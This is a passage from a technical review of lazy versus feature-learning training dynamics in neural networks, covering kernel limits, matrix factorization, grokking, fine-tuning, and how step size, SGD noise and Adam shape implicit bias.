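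The size of the remaining error depends on the curve. Suppose $\varphi(t) = 2\Phi(t) - 1$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This φ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and its linear part accounts for 95.5% of its variance and its cubic part for 4.0%. A kernel in 100 dimensions therefore quickly removes all but 4.5% of the error, but then needs on the order of 170,000 examples to reduce it to 0.5%. A much steeper curve, close to a step, has 36% of its variance outside the linear part and 26% outside the linear and cubic parts together. The separation exists in both cases, but it would be hard to notice in practice for a gentle curve.

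The one-neuron network also has an advantage, since it has the right activation function and only $d$ weights to learn. Misiakiewicz and Montanari expect order $d$ examples to be enough for very wide networks whose output scale lets the neurons move, and numerical solutions of the limiting equation support this. They say their account of intermediate widths is partly conjecture. Simon and colleagues cite later proofs, mostly from 2022 and 2023, that nonlinear networks beat kernels on Gaussian inputs when the target depends on one or a few directions.

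### Learning a low-rank quadratic

Quadratic targets connect this dispute with matrix factorization. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied targets $b_0 + \langle x, Bx\rangle$ with Gaussian inputs. Their network had $N$ hidden neurons that square their inputs, so it is the factorized model $UU^\top$, where $U$ has $N$ columns. They compared three ways of training it with unlimited data.

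- Training only the output weights combines the $N$ fixed matrices $w_jw_j^\top$. They cover very little of the space of $d\times d$ matrices.
- Training the linearized network fits a matrix of the form $\sum_j (a_jw_j^\top + w_ja_j^\top)$, where the $w_j$ are the random starting weights and the $a_j$ are free. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions perpendicular to every $w_j$. The model can match all of $B$ except the block $PBP$.
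- Training the full network with small steps fits $B$ along its $N$ leading eigenvectors, if $B$ has no negative eigenvalues.

Let $B = bb^\top$ have rank one, with $d = 100$ and $N = 50$. The random starting weights span half of the space, so $\|Pb\|^2$ is about one half and the linearized network's error is about $\|Pb\|^4$, or 25% of the target's variance. Training only the output weights leaves an error of 99.7% of the variance. The fully trained network has no error and would need only one neuron to achieve this.

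At $N = 100$ the random weights span every direction, so with unlimited data the linearized network also reaches zero error. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore prove a gap only for networks with fewer neurons than dimensions, though they expect one at greater widths for polynomials of higher degree. With limited data, the gap persists at greater widths. A lazy model with enough neurons must determine 5,050 unknown entries of $B$, and training selects the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm. With half that many measurements, as in the earlier sensing example, this fit is still far from a rank-one target.

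Li, Ma and Zhang proved that, with squared activations and a modified form of gradient descent, the factorized model can recover the target from a number of examples proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors, when the rank and condition number are fixed. For rank one, fixed features need on the order of $d^2$ examples, compared with about $d$ for the factorized model. The difference comes from the low-rank bias that lazy training removes.

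### Inputs that share the target's structure

In photographs, most of the variation lies in the coarse, low-frequency content, and the label mostly depends on that content too. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why kernels can do well on images, even though the theory for inputs spread evenly over a sphere suggests they should do poorly.

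In their model, the target depends only on $d_0$ of the $d$ input directions, and the inputs vary $r$ times as much along those directions as along the others. The staircase of polynomial degrees then follows an effective dimension,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max\{d_0,\ d/r^2\},$$

in place of $d$. Take $d = 1000$, $d_0 = 10$ and 5,000 examples. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, a kernel learns only the linear part of the target. If $r = 10$, the effective dimension is 10 and the kernel can learn up to the cubic part.

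The model predicts that kernel methods will lose accuracy if noise is added to input directions that do not matter for the task. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of 28×28 images of clothing, by adding noise to the high-frequency content of both training and test images. On the original images, a two-layer network, its linearized version, random features and the exact kernels all had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the fixed-feature methods lost accuracy rapidly, while the trained network lost much less.

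A good kernel score on clean images is weak evidence that a network trained on them is lazy, because the two methods can perform similarly when the kernel's fixed features suit the task. Their performance differs when the inputs contain a lot of irrelevant variation, which a trained network can learn to ignore.

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) observed this in a small example in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*. Their networks received two angles, each given as a cosine and a sine, and had to decide whether exactly one of the angles lay in a chosen half of its circle. With the halves aligned to the axes, the answer depends only on the signs of the two sines. They left a square region of angle pairs out of the training data. Networks that started from small weights learned to ignore the cosines and answered correctly in the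 missing region, while those that started from large weights mixed all four inputs at random and failed there. The networks had only 100 hidden units, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not show how much it matters in large networks.

### How much trained networks change

Chizat and colleagues' argument also needs evidence that successful networks leave the lazy regime. In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) trained two copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights, one normally and one with its output scaled by 100. They tracked the share of ReLU neurons that kept their activation status, and how similar the tangent kernel and the last hidden layer remained to their starting values. All three measures stayed close to 1 in the scaled network but fell steadily in the normal one, where a large share of the neurons switched status.

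George and colleagues also compared the two copies at equal training loss instead of equal training time. This avoids much of the problem with the 2019 comparison, in which the linearized networks had not finished fitting. In one test they gave random labels to 15% of the training images. Both copies at first learned only the correctly labelled images, while the loss on the others rose. The lazy copy began to memorize the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images was still 1.5, while the normal copy began only when that loss had fallen to 1.25. The normal copy's best test loss was also lower.

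The factorized model gives a simple explanation of this delay. Starting from small values, it learns a target's eigenvalues one at a time, largest first. If the large eigenvalues are signal and the small ones are noise, it learns nearly all of the signal before much of the noise, while gradient descent directly on the matrix learns both together. Real networks are far more complicated, but George and colleagues derive a similar ordering in an exactly solvable quadratic model.

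The linear approximation holds at the start of training. The position paper *Position* (2026) cites the comparison by Lee and colleagues (2019) as the standard test, in which the loss and predictions of real networks track those of their linearized versions early on. The match improves with width and fades as features change. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) describes the same tests in more detail. On datasets of up to 256 examples, the agreement extended to individual weights. A wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 also tracked its linearized version, but training stopped somewhat below 80% training accuracy, when a gap in test accuracy was already opening. The linearized model therefore predicts the early, easy part of training well, but is less informative about the part that separates a good classifier from a mediocre one.

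### Fine-tuning

A network that starts from trained weights has less to change, so fine-tuning is a natural place to look for lazy behaviour. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, noting that earlier tests also found cases where the linear approximation failed. They add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards the pretrained ones.

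Let $\gamma$ be the strength of this penalty, $E_0$ the size of the pretrained model's error on the new task, and $C$ a bound on how fast the outputs change with the weights. For squared error, the weights after training time $t$ lie within

$$2\,C\,E_0\,\frac{1 - e^{-\gamma t}}{\gamma}$$

of their starting values. Without the penalty, the bound is $2CE_0t$ and grows forever. With it, the distance never exceeds $2CE_0/\gamma$. A strong penalty also limits what the model can learn, and in their tests a strength of 50 hurt performance. The corresponding bound on the difference between the model's outputs and those of the linearized model still grows in proportion to $t$. The claim that the two stay close over a whole run therefore rests mostly on experiments.

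Rahimi Afzal and colleagues ran experiments with LoRA, a popular method that keeps the large weight matrices fixed and trains a low-rank correction to each, written as a product of two thin matrices. Usually one factor starts at random and the other at zero, as in the two-factor model $uv$ started at $(u_0, 0)$. The correction is then zero at the start but has a nonzero gradient, so a linear approximation can be useful. They found that the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel before fine-tuning were strongly related to the fine-tuned model's performance.

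Near-linearity is also useful in task arithmetic, which adds the weight changes from several fine-tuning runs to combine the skills learned in each (*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, 2026). In an exactly linear model, the effects of these changes on the output also add up, so the combined result is easier to predict.

Even so, lazy training does not explain where good features come from. The tangent kernel of a pretrained model depends on weights already shaped by long training, whereas the theorems of Jacot and colleagues and Du and colleagues concern random weights. A language model can be nearly linear during fine-tuning because it already learned useful features during pretraining, which was not lazy.

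### What the lazy proofs do explain

Critics often object that the convergence theorems need impractically wide networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) calculates that its theorem would require $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ neurons even on small test problems. These widths are partly a weakness of particular proofs, and Misiakewicz and Montanari trace a series of results that lowered the requirement. With a modified scaling and a suitable initialization, a two-layer network needs on the order of $n\log n$ weights for $n$ training examples, or about 540,000 weights for 50,000 examples, ignoring constants. The stronger objection to the lazy theory concerns what such a network learns once it fits the data.

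The theory also reproduces the puzzle that started much of this research, that a model can fit random noise and still predict well. With $n$ between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, unpenalized kernel regression fits every noisy training label exactly, and its test error is as low as any inner-product kernel can achieve. Its prediction is the sum of a smooth polynomial of degree $\ell$ and a function that corrects the value at each training point with spikes so narrow that they add almost nothing to the error at new inputs. At least in high dimensions, then, a perfect fit to noisy labels can be harmless without feature learning.

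Simon and colleagues add that one can accurately predict a linearized network's test error from the kernel and the data, and that linearized networks reproduce double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. But linearized networks lack the nonconvex behaviour that makes real training hard to analyse.

### Where fixed features predict better

Feature learning is not always an advantage. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, tested tangent kernels on a standard set of small problems from the UCI repository. The kernels beat random forests, the previous best method, and the matching finite networks. With 10 to 640 training images from CIFAR-10, a convolutional tangent kernel beat a ResNet-34 by 1 to 3 percentage points. With so few images, a network has little data to learn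 features from, so the features built into the architecture are a safer choice.

The lazy solution is optimal for some regression problems. Suppose the true coefficients are independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variance, and the data are noiseless but fewer than the coefficients. The fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm is then the posterior mean, so no method has a lower expected squared error. A diagonal network reaches this fit from large initial weights, but small ones lead to a sparse fit with many coefficients near zero, even though none of the true coefficients are exactly zero. In the earlier example with the observation $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, if the true vector is (0.4, 0.8), the lazy network recovers it exactly, while the sparse solution (0, 1) has a squared error of 0.2.

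Learned features can also capture the wrong pattern. George and colleagues examined data in which an irrelevant feature usually agrees with the label and is easier to learn than the real one. The examples that fit this shortcut are the easy ones, and normal training favours easy examples more strongly than lazy training does. The same bias towards easy examples that delays the memorization of wrong labels therefore makes a network learn the shortcut sooner.

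## Between lazy and rich

Lazy and rich training are the two ends of a range. A network's place on it depends on its output scale, its width and the relative size of its layers. A network can also be lazy in one part and rich in another, or start lazy and become rich.

### One matrix in both regimes

Let $W = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have $k$ columns and independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation $\alpha$. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, showed that for large $k$, gradient flow on the factors approximately follows

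$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\left(WW^\top + \tau^2 I\right)^{1/2}\nabla f(W) - \nabla f(W)\left(W^\top W + \tau^2 I\right)^{1/2},\qquad \tau = \alpha^2 k .$$

The number $\tau$ is roughly the squared length of each row of $U$ and $V$ at the start of training. It acts as a threshold for the singular values of $W$.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Follow one singular value $s$ of $W$ and suppose that its singular vectors $u$ and $v$ stay fixed. Let $p = U^\top u$ and $q = V^\top v$, so that $s = \langle p, q\rangle$. In a wide random start, $p$ and $q$ are nearly perpendicular and both have squared length close to $\tau$. If the loss pulls on this pair with strength $g$, then $dp/dt = gq$ and $dq/dt = gp$, so the two squared lengths stay equal. Call their common value $\ell$. Then $ds/dt = 2g\ell$ and $d\ell/dt = 2gs$, so $\ell^2 - s^2$ keeps its starting value $\tau^2$, and

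$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}\; g .$$

When $s$ is far below the threshold $\tau$, it grows at speed $2\tau g$, as it would under gradient descent on the entries of $W$, so the model is lazy along this direction. When $s$ is far above $\tau$, it grows at speed $2sg$, as in a balanced factorization started near zero. The cosine of the angle between $p$ and $q$ is $s/\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$, so $p$ and $q$ align in the hidden layer as $s$ grows past $\tau$.

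In the earlier example with target values 4 and 1, when the larger value reaches 3.6, the smaller has reached 0.89 if $\tau = 10$, 0.21 if $\tau = 0.1$, and 0.008 if $\tau = 0.001$. If the target values are 4 and 0.01 and $\tau = 0.1$, the larger value crosses the threshold and the smaller never does, so the same model is rich along one direction and lazy along the other until training ends. The speed is also nonzero whenever the loss gradient with respect to the product is nonzero, so the flow does not stall at the origin as a balanced model does.

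Tu and colleagues applied this to a low-rank $d\times d$ matrix observed in full but with noise. The singular values of the true matrix are proportional to $d$. If $\tau$ is much larger than $d$, every direction stays lazy, the model learns signal and noise together, and its error never approaches zero. If $\tau$ is much smaller than $d$, the signal directions cross the threshold and converge while the noise directions are still small. Training must stop at that point, because the model later fits the noise too. A smaller $\tau$ lowers the error but makes training take longer.

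The lazy case needs a very wide factorization. If the entries of $W$ also have to start small, $k$ must exceed roughly $d^2$, which is 10,000 columns for a $100\times100$ matrix. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is why lazy training is rare in practice. The required width depends on the task, however. A full-rank target with entries of the same size has a largest singular value of only about $\sqrt d$, so a width just above $d$ can be enough.

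### Layers of unequal size

The threshold formula assumes that both layers start at the same scale. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the smallest model with unequal layers, a linear network with one hidden unit. It computes $\beta = aw$, where $a$ is a number and $w$ a vector, and gradient flow conserves the imbalance $\delta = a^2 - \|w\|^2$. The learned vector moves according to

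$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -\left(a^2 I + ww^\top\right)\nabla L(\beta).$$

If $\delta$ is large and positive, $a^2I$ dominates and hardly changes, so the flow is gradient descent on $\beta$ and training is lazy. If the layers are balanced, training from a small initialization is rich. If $\delta$ is large and negative, $ww^\top$ dominates, so $\beta$ can at first move only along the direction of $w$.

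For example, let the target be $\beta_* = (0.6, 0.8)$, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and start at $a = 0$ and $w = (10, 0)$. The output weight $a$ reaches 0.06 within about 0.05 units of time, so $\beta = (0.6, 0)$, the best fit along the starting direction. Then $w$ turns towards the target at a rate proportional to $1/|\delta| = 0.01$, and the cosine of the angle between them takes about 220 units to reach 0.99. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime.

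*From Lazy to Rich* extends the exact solutions to matrices whose layers satisfy $U^\top U - V^\top V = \delta I$. It assumes inputs of the same kind and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output. As $|\delta|$ grows, the learning curves change from S-shaped to exponential, and all singular values are learned at the same speed. A learned singular value $s$ ends up divided between the layers, with squared strengths

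$$\sqrt{s^2 + \tfrac{\delta^2}{4}} + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\ \text{ in } U \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{s^2 + \tfrac{\delta^2}{4}} - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\ \text{ in } V .$$

For $s = 1$ and $\delta = 100$, these are 100.01 and 0.01. The large layer is close to a multiple of the identity and has learned almost nothing about the task. The small layer has learned the task's structure but is too small to affect the tangent kernel, so a lazy network can contain task-specific features.

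Whether training is lazy also depends on the network's shape. Suppose a network has ten inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. If the output weights start large and the input weights start small, the input weights adapt quickly and training is lazy. If the input weights start large, the hidden units at first respond to only two directions in the ten-dimensional input space. The target usually depends on other directions too, so the network first fits the part it can with those two, then slowly turns its input weights.

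Kunin and colleagues found that nonlinear networks behave differently. In a ReLU network, the direction of a neuron's input weights determines which inputs activate it. The neuron turns at a speed proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\mu^2} + \delta}{2\mu},\qquad \mu = |a|\,\|w\| .$$

For a neuron with $\mu = 0.01$, this factor is 1 if its layers are balanced, about 100 if $\delta = 1$, and about 0.01 if $\delta = -1$. So a small neuron with a relatively large output weight turns very fast. Its weights move only a little, but the set of inputs that activate it changes, and so does the kernel. The same imbalance makes a linear network lazy, because a linear network has no activation pattern to change. Azulay and colleagues' advice to start from balanced layers therefore does not carry over to ReLU networks. Kunin and colleagues derived this for two-layer networks, and their evidence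 for deeper ones is experimental.

### Great width without laziness

Chizat and colleagues traced lazy training in wide networks to the factor that multiplies the output. The threshold $\tau$ leads to the same conclusion for a two-layer linear network. With $m$ hidden units, standard Gaussian weights and an output factor $c$, $\tau = cm$. At $m = 10{,}000$, the factor $1/\sqrt m$ gives $\tau = 100$, far above ordinary singular values, and $\tau$ keeps rising with width. The mean-field factor $1/m$ gives $\tau = 1$ at every width.

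Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this idea to deep networks in 2020 with the maximal-update parametrization (μP). It sets each layer's scale and step size so that the features still change during training as the width grows. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) uses a scaling of this kind. The table compares that scaling with the lazy one for $D$ inputs, hidden layers of width $N$ and standard Gaussian weights.

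| Part of the network | Lazy scaling | Feature-learning scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | $1/\sqrt D$ | $1/\sqrt D$ |
| Hidden layer to hidden layer | $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Last hidden layer to output | $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/N$ |
| Step size | constant | proportional to $N$ |

Only the last factor changes, becoming smaller. As in the two-layer case, each activation must therefore change by an amount of order one to change the output by one, however wide the network is. The smaller factor also shrinks the gradients, so the step size must grow to compensate.

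Even with this scaling, some directions can stay lazy. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves a two-layer linear network with the output factor $1/(\gamma_0N)$, where the constant $\gamma_0$ sets how rich training is. If both layers start with unit variance, learning a direction in which the target has strength $\theta$ multiplies the variance of the hidden representation along that direction by $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\theta^2}$. For $\gamma_0 = 1$, this factor is about 10 for $\theta = 10$ and 1.005 for $\theta = 0.1$.

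Very deep residual networks can also mix lazy and rich behavior. In the "lazy-ODE" regime described earlier, each layer is nearly linear in its own weights, but the hidden activations still change. With $L = 10{,}000$ layers, each multiplied by $L^{-3/4}$, the nonlinear part of each layer's change is about a tenth of the linear part. The inputs to later layers change during training, so the network as a whole is not linear in its weights, which a layer-by-layer test for laziness would miss.

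### Grokking as a late change of regime

Grokking is a jump in a network's test accuracy long after it has fitted its training data. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits the data with its initial features and later learns better ones.

They demonstrated this on addition modulo 23. The input encodes two numbers from 0 to 22, and the network has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 23. They used 90% of the 529 possible pairs, about 476, for training. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units by plain gradient descent on squared error, with no weight decay. It grokked, and its weights grew during training. Earlier explanations had attributed grokking to weights shrinking late in training, which cannot be the cause here.

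Changing the output scale alone lengthened or removed the delay. The same was true in two settings where other researchers had found grokking. On MNIST digits, where unusually large starting weights had caused the delay, an output scale of 0.0001 removed it without changing those starting weights. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, a scale of 0.15 removed it.

Kumar and colleagues analysed a simpler problem, the rank-one quadratic target $\tfrac12\langle\beta_*, x\rangle^2$ in $D$ dimensions. With more than about $D$ examples but far fewer than $D^2$, only a network that learns features can learn this target, so the lazy solution can fit the training data and still predict badly. In their run, the test error first rose because the initial kernel favours linear functions and the target has no linear part. It fell after one to two thousand steps, when the neurons' weights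 began to line up with $\beta_*$. The network never generalized when it had too few examples, and its test error fell together with its training error when it had enough.

Weight decay can also cause the change of regime, and the diagonal network $\beta = u^2 - v^2$ shows how. Add the penalty $\tfrac c2(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2)$ to the loss. The penalty shrinks each product $u_iv_i$ as $e^{-2ct}$ but leaves the ratio $u_i/v_i$ to the data, so

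$$\beta(t) = 2\alpha^2e^{-2ct}\,\sinh(X^\top\nu(t)).$$

While the model keeps fitting the data almost exactly, its solution at time $t$ is close to the one it would have reached without the penalty from starting weights of size $\alpha e^{-ct}$. For example, suppose the observation is $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, the true vector is $(0, 1)$, $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 0.001$. The model fits the observation by about $t = 0.2$, at $(0.39, 0.80)$, with a squared error of 0.19 against the true vector. By $t = 2{,}300$, the effective starting size is 0.1 and the error has fallen to about 0.01, while the training loss has stayed close to zero.

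*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses this two-stage path more generally, in which training converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. It notes that without weight decay the change tends to come much later and be less sharp. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several setups with large initial weights and small weight decay.

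If the delay comes from a lazy start, a richer start should remove it. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists larger targets, smaller inputs, smaller starting weights and a smaller output scale as ways to make the start richer. Kunin and colleagues shortened the delay in a one-layer transformer by shrinking only the starting weights of the embedding, the layer that turns input symbols into vectors. The embedding held under 6% of the parameters.

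These experiments are good evidence that a lazy start can cause grokking and that a richer one can prevent it, but they don't show that every case works this way. Kumar and colleagues cannot predict how long the delay will last, and they say that the role of adaptive optimizers, which were common in earlier examples, remains poorly understood. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization unclear.

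### What one gradient step learns

Bhandarkar and Hanin asked what features a deep linear network has after a single gradient step, in the limit of infinite width. Before the step, the similarity between two examples in any hidden layer equals their similarity as inputs. Let $K$ be the table of these similarities for $n$ training examples with targets $y$. After a step of size $\eta$, the table for layer $\ell$ is

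$$K + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,K y y^\top K,\qquad d_\ell = \frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

The new term has rank one and points towards the targets. It grows quickly with depth, since $d_\ell$ is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers.

These features do not always help. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted a new predictor to them with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They got the predictor from the original features multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This scaling undoes some of the penalty's shrinkage but also amplifies noise. For a linear target and inputs that vary equally in all directions, no step size makes the new features beat the original ones with a well-tuned penalty. The new features do better when the inputs vary much more along one direction and the target depends strongly enough on that direction.

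### How pretraining scale affects fine-tuning

The starting scale of pretraining still matters when a second task begins. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, trained a diagonal network on one task, reset its output weights and trained it on another. As before, the final solution minimizes a function that lies between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, but now each coordinate has its own scale. If the output weights restart at zero, the scale for a coordinate with pretrained value $b$ is

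$$2c\,(1+r)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(b/c)^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining and $r$, between −1 and 1, measures how much larger the first layer was than the output layer. A larger scale makes a coordinate cheaper to use and its training lazier.

With $c = 0.01$ and equal layers ($r = 0$), a coordinate that pretraining set to 1 has a scale of about 2, while an unused one has 0.04. Fine-tuning is therefore biased toward reusing pretrained coordinates, but it is lazy on them and spreads weight across them. With a much smaller first layer, $r = -0.98$, the scales fall to 0.04 and 0.0008. Fine-tuning is still biased toward reused coordinates, but both scales are now small enough to favour sparse solutions, so the network can select the few pretrained features that the new task needs. If $c$ is very large, pretraining barely affects the scales and fine-tuning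 is lazy for every coordinate. If the scales are all close to zero, fine-tuning is rich but makes almost no use of what pretraining learned.

Anguita and colleagues conclude that a smaller initialization scale in the earlier layers is best when the new task uses a subset of the old features. Their formula for the generalization error relies on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They also found that the same initialization scales affected generalization in ResNets trained on images and transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

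## Other optimizers and nonlinear networks

Most of the results so far assume infinitely small steps, gradients computed on all the data, and a model that is linear in its input. Practitioners take large steps on random batches of examples, often with an optimizer such as Adam, and their networks are nonlinear. Each of these differences has its own effect on which solution training reaches.

### Large steps

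The diagonal network $\beta = u^2 - v^2$ shows exactly what finite steps do. Let all weights start at α, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to β, and write $z = 2\eta g$ for step size η. One step of gradient descent multiplies $u_i$ by $1 - z_i$ and $v_i$ by $1 + z_i$, so it multiplies their product by $1 - z_i^2$. Under gradient flow this product stays at $\alpha^2$, and that constant determines which function the flow minimizes. With finite steps it ends at

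$$p_i = \alpha^2 e^{-G_i},\qquad G_i = -\sum_{\text{steps}}\log|1 - z_i^2| .$$

The steps also change the ratio $u_i/v_i$. Tracking its logarithm gives

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{\beta_i}{2p_i} = (X^\top\nu)_i - D_i,\qquad D_i = \sum_{\text{steps}}\left(\log\left|\frac{1+z_i}{1-z_i}\right| - 2z_i\right).$$

When $G = D = 0$, this is the gradient-flow formula. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* derived the general version in 2023 and called $G$ the gain. The paper also showed that $D$ is negligible for moderate step sizes, so the run ends where gradient flow would end if it started from the smaller weights $\sqrt{p_i}$.

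Large steps can favor sparse solutions, as smaller starting weights do, but only if the gain is similar on every coordinate. For small α, the minimized function is close to a weighted ℓ1 norm in which coordinate $i$ has weight $\log(1/\alpha^2) + G_i$, where $G_i$ is the gain on that coordinate. With α = 0.1, the first term is 4.6. If the gain is 2.3 on the coordinates that the true sparse vector uses and zero on the others, the norm penalizes the correct coordinates 1.5 times as heavily as the wrong ones.

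In full-batch gradient descent for sparse regression with Gaussian inputs, the first gradient is close to $-\beta^*$, where $\beta^*$ is the true vector, so it is large where $\beta^*$ is nonzero and nearly zero elsewhere. By contrast, the gradient from a single random example has expected square $\|\beta^*\|_2^2 + 2(\beta^*_i)^2$ on coordinate $i$. If $\beta^*$ has three equal nonzero entries, this is only 1.67 times as large on those coordinates as on the others. Stochastic gradient descent therefore shrinks the effective starting weights almost evenly. In the 2023 experiments, with 20 examples, 30 coordinates and three nonzero entries, larger steps lowered the test error of stochastic descent and raised that of full-batch descent.

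Both effects are strongest at the edge of stability, where the step size is just below the value at which training diverges. These steps are too large for the curvature of the loss at the sparse solution, so gradient descent oscillates around that solution. Only the correct coordinates oscillate, because the weights behind the others are almost zero. The gain on the correct coordinates keeps growing, and those coordinates drift towards zero.

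The second correction, $D$, which Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) call the drift in *Mind the Drift*, can change this outcome. One step with $z = 0.1$ adds 0.01 to the gain and only 0.0007 to the drift, but one with $z = 0.9$ adds 1.66 and 1.14. Because the drift depends on the sign of the gradient, it builds up while a coordinate moves steadily in one direction, as in early training, and cancels when successive gradients alternate in sign. The gain continues to grow in both cases. When a coordinate grows steadily, the drift pushes it further in the same direction, which can offset the higher penalty from the gain. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that large steps do not always hurt sparse recovery. Their modified gradient descent, which redistributes the gain across coordinates, found the correct coordinates in large-step runs where the ordinary algorithm failed.

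So the diagonal network's endpoint still minimizes a function from the same family as under gradient flow. But $G$ and $D$ depend on every gradient during training, so one can compute the function only after the run ends.

### Noise from random batches

The factor $1 - z^2$ also explains why noise alone favors sparsity. A random gradient of either sign multiplies one weight by $1 - z$ and the other by $1 + z$, so their product shrinks even if the gradients average to zero. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, made this exact for a continuous-time model of stochastic descent. With step size γ and inputs of unit variance, the effective starting weights are

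$$\alpha_\infty = \alpha\,\exp\left(-2\gamma\int_0^\infty L\,dt\right),$$

where $L$ is a quarter of the mean squared error. The noise is proportional to the remaining error, so it acts for as long as the model has not fitted the data. The slower the loss falls, the sparser the solution. If γ is 0.01 and the integral is 100, the model behaves as if it had started from weights about seven times smaller. In their test with 40 examples, 100 coordinates and five nonzero entries, stochastic descent generalized better than full-batch descent at every initialization scale they tried.

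For matrix products, the evidence concerns the order of learning. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model stochastic descent as gradient flow plus random noise whose size depends on the current weights. They assume balanced factors whose singular vectors align with those of the target, and a fresh batch of Gaussian inputs at every step. Each singular value $w$ of the product, with target $s$, then follows its own equation. For $L$ factors, step size η and batches of $b$ examples, the variance of the noise in this equation is

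$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,2L^2(s-w)^2\,w^{4(L-1)/L} .$$

The noise is negligible while $w$ is near zero and vanishes again when $w$ reaches the target $s$. It peaks when $w$ is at 50% of the target for two factors and 60% for four.

In simulations the singular values still rose one after another, largest first, but more slowly than under gradient descent. The pattern also held when the factors were not exactly balanced or aligned. When the labels contained random errors, each singular value kept fluctuating around its target instead of settling there.

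These experiments cannot show whether noise changes which solution training selects, because unlimited fresh inputs determine the target completely. The sparsity result for diagonal networks, by contrast, applies to data that many solutions fit. There is no comparable formula for matrix completion, and the 2023 paper on diagonal networks described the effects of noise and large steps in matrix products as out of reach.

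### Why Adam depends on the hidden basis

Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so all weights move at similar speeds regardless of gradient size. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows how this affects a factorization $W = UV^\top$ with $k$ columns in each factor.

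1. Let $Q$ be any $k\times k$ rotation. Replacing $U$ by $UQ$ and $V$ by $VQ$ mixes the hidden units but, as before, leaves the product unchanged.
2. The gradient for $U$ is $\nabla f(W)V$. After the rotation it is $\nabla f(W)VQ$, which is the old gradient rotated in the same way.
3. A gradient step therefore turns $UQ$ into $(U - \eta\nabla f(W)V)Q$. The two runs stay rotated copies of each other, and their products agree at every step. The same is true with momentum.
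4. Adam's first step moves each weight by about η in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Taking signs does not commute with rotation, so the two runs have different products after one step.

For example, suppose the gradient for one row of $U$ is $(3, 4)$. Adam moves that row along $-(1, 1)$. If we rotate the hidden units so that the same gradient becomes $(5, 0)$, Adam moves along $-(1, 0)$, which is $-(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original coordinates. In those coordinates, gradient descent moves along $-(3, 4)$ in both cases.

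Singh shows that, among update rules that depend only on the current gradient matrix $G$, those that respect the rotation from $G$ to $GQ$ are exactly those whose update has the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$ for some matrix function $H$. The proof uses the fact that the rotation does not change $GG^\top$, the table of inner products between the rows of $G$. Gradient descent has this form with a constant $H$. The idealized version of Muon, a recent optimizer, also has this form. It replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same singular vectors and all nonzero singular values set to 1. Adam, RMSProp and other rules that rescale each entry separately do not have this form.

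One can correct Adam by dividing the updates to all the weights by a single shared number. Without momentum, this "scalar Adam" is gradient descent with a varying step size, so in the limit of small steps it follows the same path as gradient flow and ends at the same point. Singh checked numerically that the version with momentum behaves the same way.

### Adam and Muon on low-rank recovery

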